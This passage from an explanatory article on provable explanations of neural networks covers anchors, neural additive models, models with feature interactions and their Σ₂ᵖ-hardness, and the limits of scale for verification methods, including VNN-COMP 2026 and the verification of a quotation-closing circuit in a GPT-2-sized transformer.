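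Bassan and colleagues also checked how often sampled explanations are sufficient when the free pixels can change only within a small radius. Anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of photographs. Computing an anchor took about a second or less, while a proof may take hundreds or thousands of times as long.

### Architectures that make explanations cheaper

The loan model was easy to explain because each feature adds its own amount to the score. Neural additive models keep this property but replace each term with a small network that has a single input:

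score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses this structure to find minimum sufficient sets. For a positive prediction, it computes how far each term can fall when its feature varies and ranks the features by this drop. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives a minimum set. If a sufficient set includes a feature with a small drop and leaves out one with a larger drop, swapping the two lowers the total drop of the free features, so the set stays sufficient.

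The algorithm ranks the features by narrowing a lower and an upper limit on each one's drop until the ranges no longer overlap, so it doesn't need the exact drops. It can do this for all the features in parallel, but features with nearly equal drops take more steps to separate. A binary search then finds how many features the algorithm can free, using about ten queries for a thousand features. The ranking requires additional queries, but each involves only one small network.

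Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a high income mattering only when debts are also high. The example network isn't additive, since h1 depends on the sum of x1 and x2. Refaeli and colleagues studied models whose terms can each depend on several features. They proved that finding a minimum set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each term uses at most a fixed number of features, and described two ways around this.

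One option is to limit which features interact. If the interactions link the features into small separate groups, the algorithm can treat each group as a single term and still find a minimum set. The other option is to demand a stronger guarantee, in which a free feature may take different values in different terms at the same time. This lets the solver bound each term separately, but the guarantee is stricter than necessary because no real input behaves this way. Suppose two terms share a feature. When the feature is 0, the first term contributes −2 and the second contributes 3, and when it is 1, the contributions are reversed. The true total is 1 either way, but the stronger guarantee has to allow for −4.

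Refaeli and colleagues compared both with two versions of the deletion algorithm on nine tabular datasets. With small groups, their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets and the fastest to compute on seven. On the German credit data, they contained 31% of the features and took 216 seconds, compared with 55% and 1,620 seconds for the better deletion version. With the stronger guarantee, their explanations were the fastest to compute on eight datasets but the smallest on only four. On COMPAS, they contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for one of the deletion versions.

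Users have to train such a model from scratch, so none of this helps with an existing network. The German credit models were also only 72.5% accurate, barely above the 70% from labeling every applicant a good risk.

### Limits of scale in late 2026

A claim that a method "scales" means little without saying what it computes. These are the largest cases among the studies described here:

| Task | Size reached | Result |
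|---|---|---|
| List every linear region | 5 inputs, 64 ReLUs | about 5 million regions |
| Find a minimal set, with almost every query settled | about 100 ReLUs | under a minute per image |
| Find a sufficient set, with many features unknown | about 230,000 ReLUs | over an hour per image |

The second row is partly inferred. De Palma and colleagues write that earlier work could prove minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On their own 100-ReLU network, the average time per image was below the time limit for a single query, so few queries can have timed out. The networks in the first and third rows differ in number of ReLUs by a factor of more than 3,000, but the methods are used to answer very different questions.

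Progress in verification doesn't carry over directly to explanations, because each explanation needs many queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares the scalability and speed of verifiers, all of which the organisers ran on standard cloud hardware. Its results measure how well a tool handles individual queries. A verifier that settles each query in one minute would take 13 hours to test the 784 pixels of a digit image one by one.

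The exact guarantees obtained for transformers are narrower still. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one task, in a model about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2. The circuit has three connections and closes quotation marks. To make the check possible, the researchers removed the normalisation layers after training and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The result covers 1,280 listed prompts, a finite set that a computer could also go through one by one, rather than a continuous region. The paper states that verifying arbitrary language models from end to end is not its goal.
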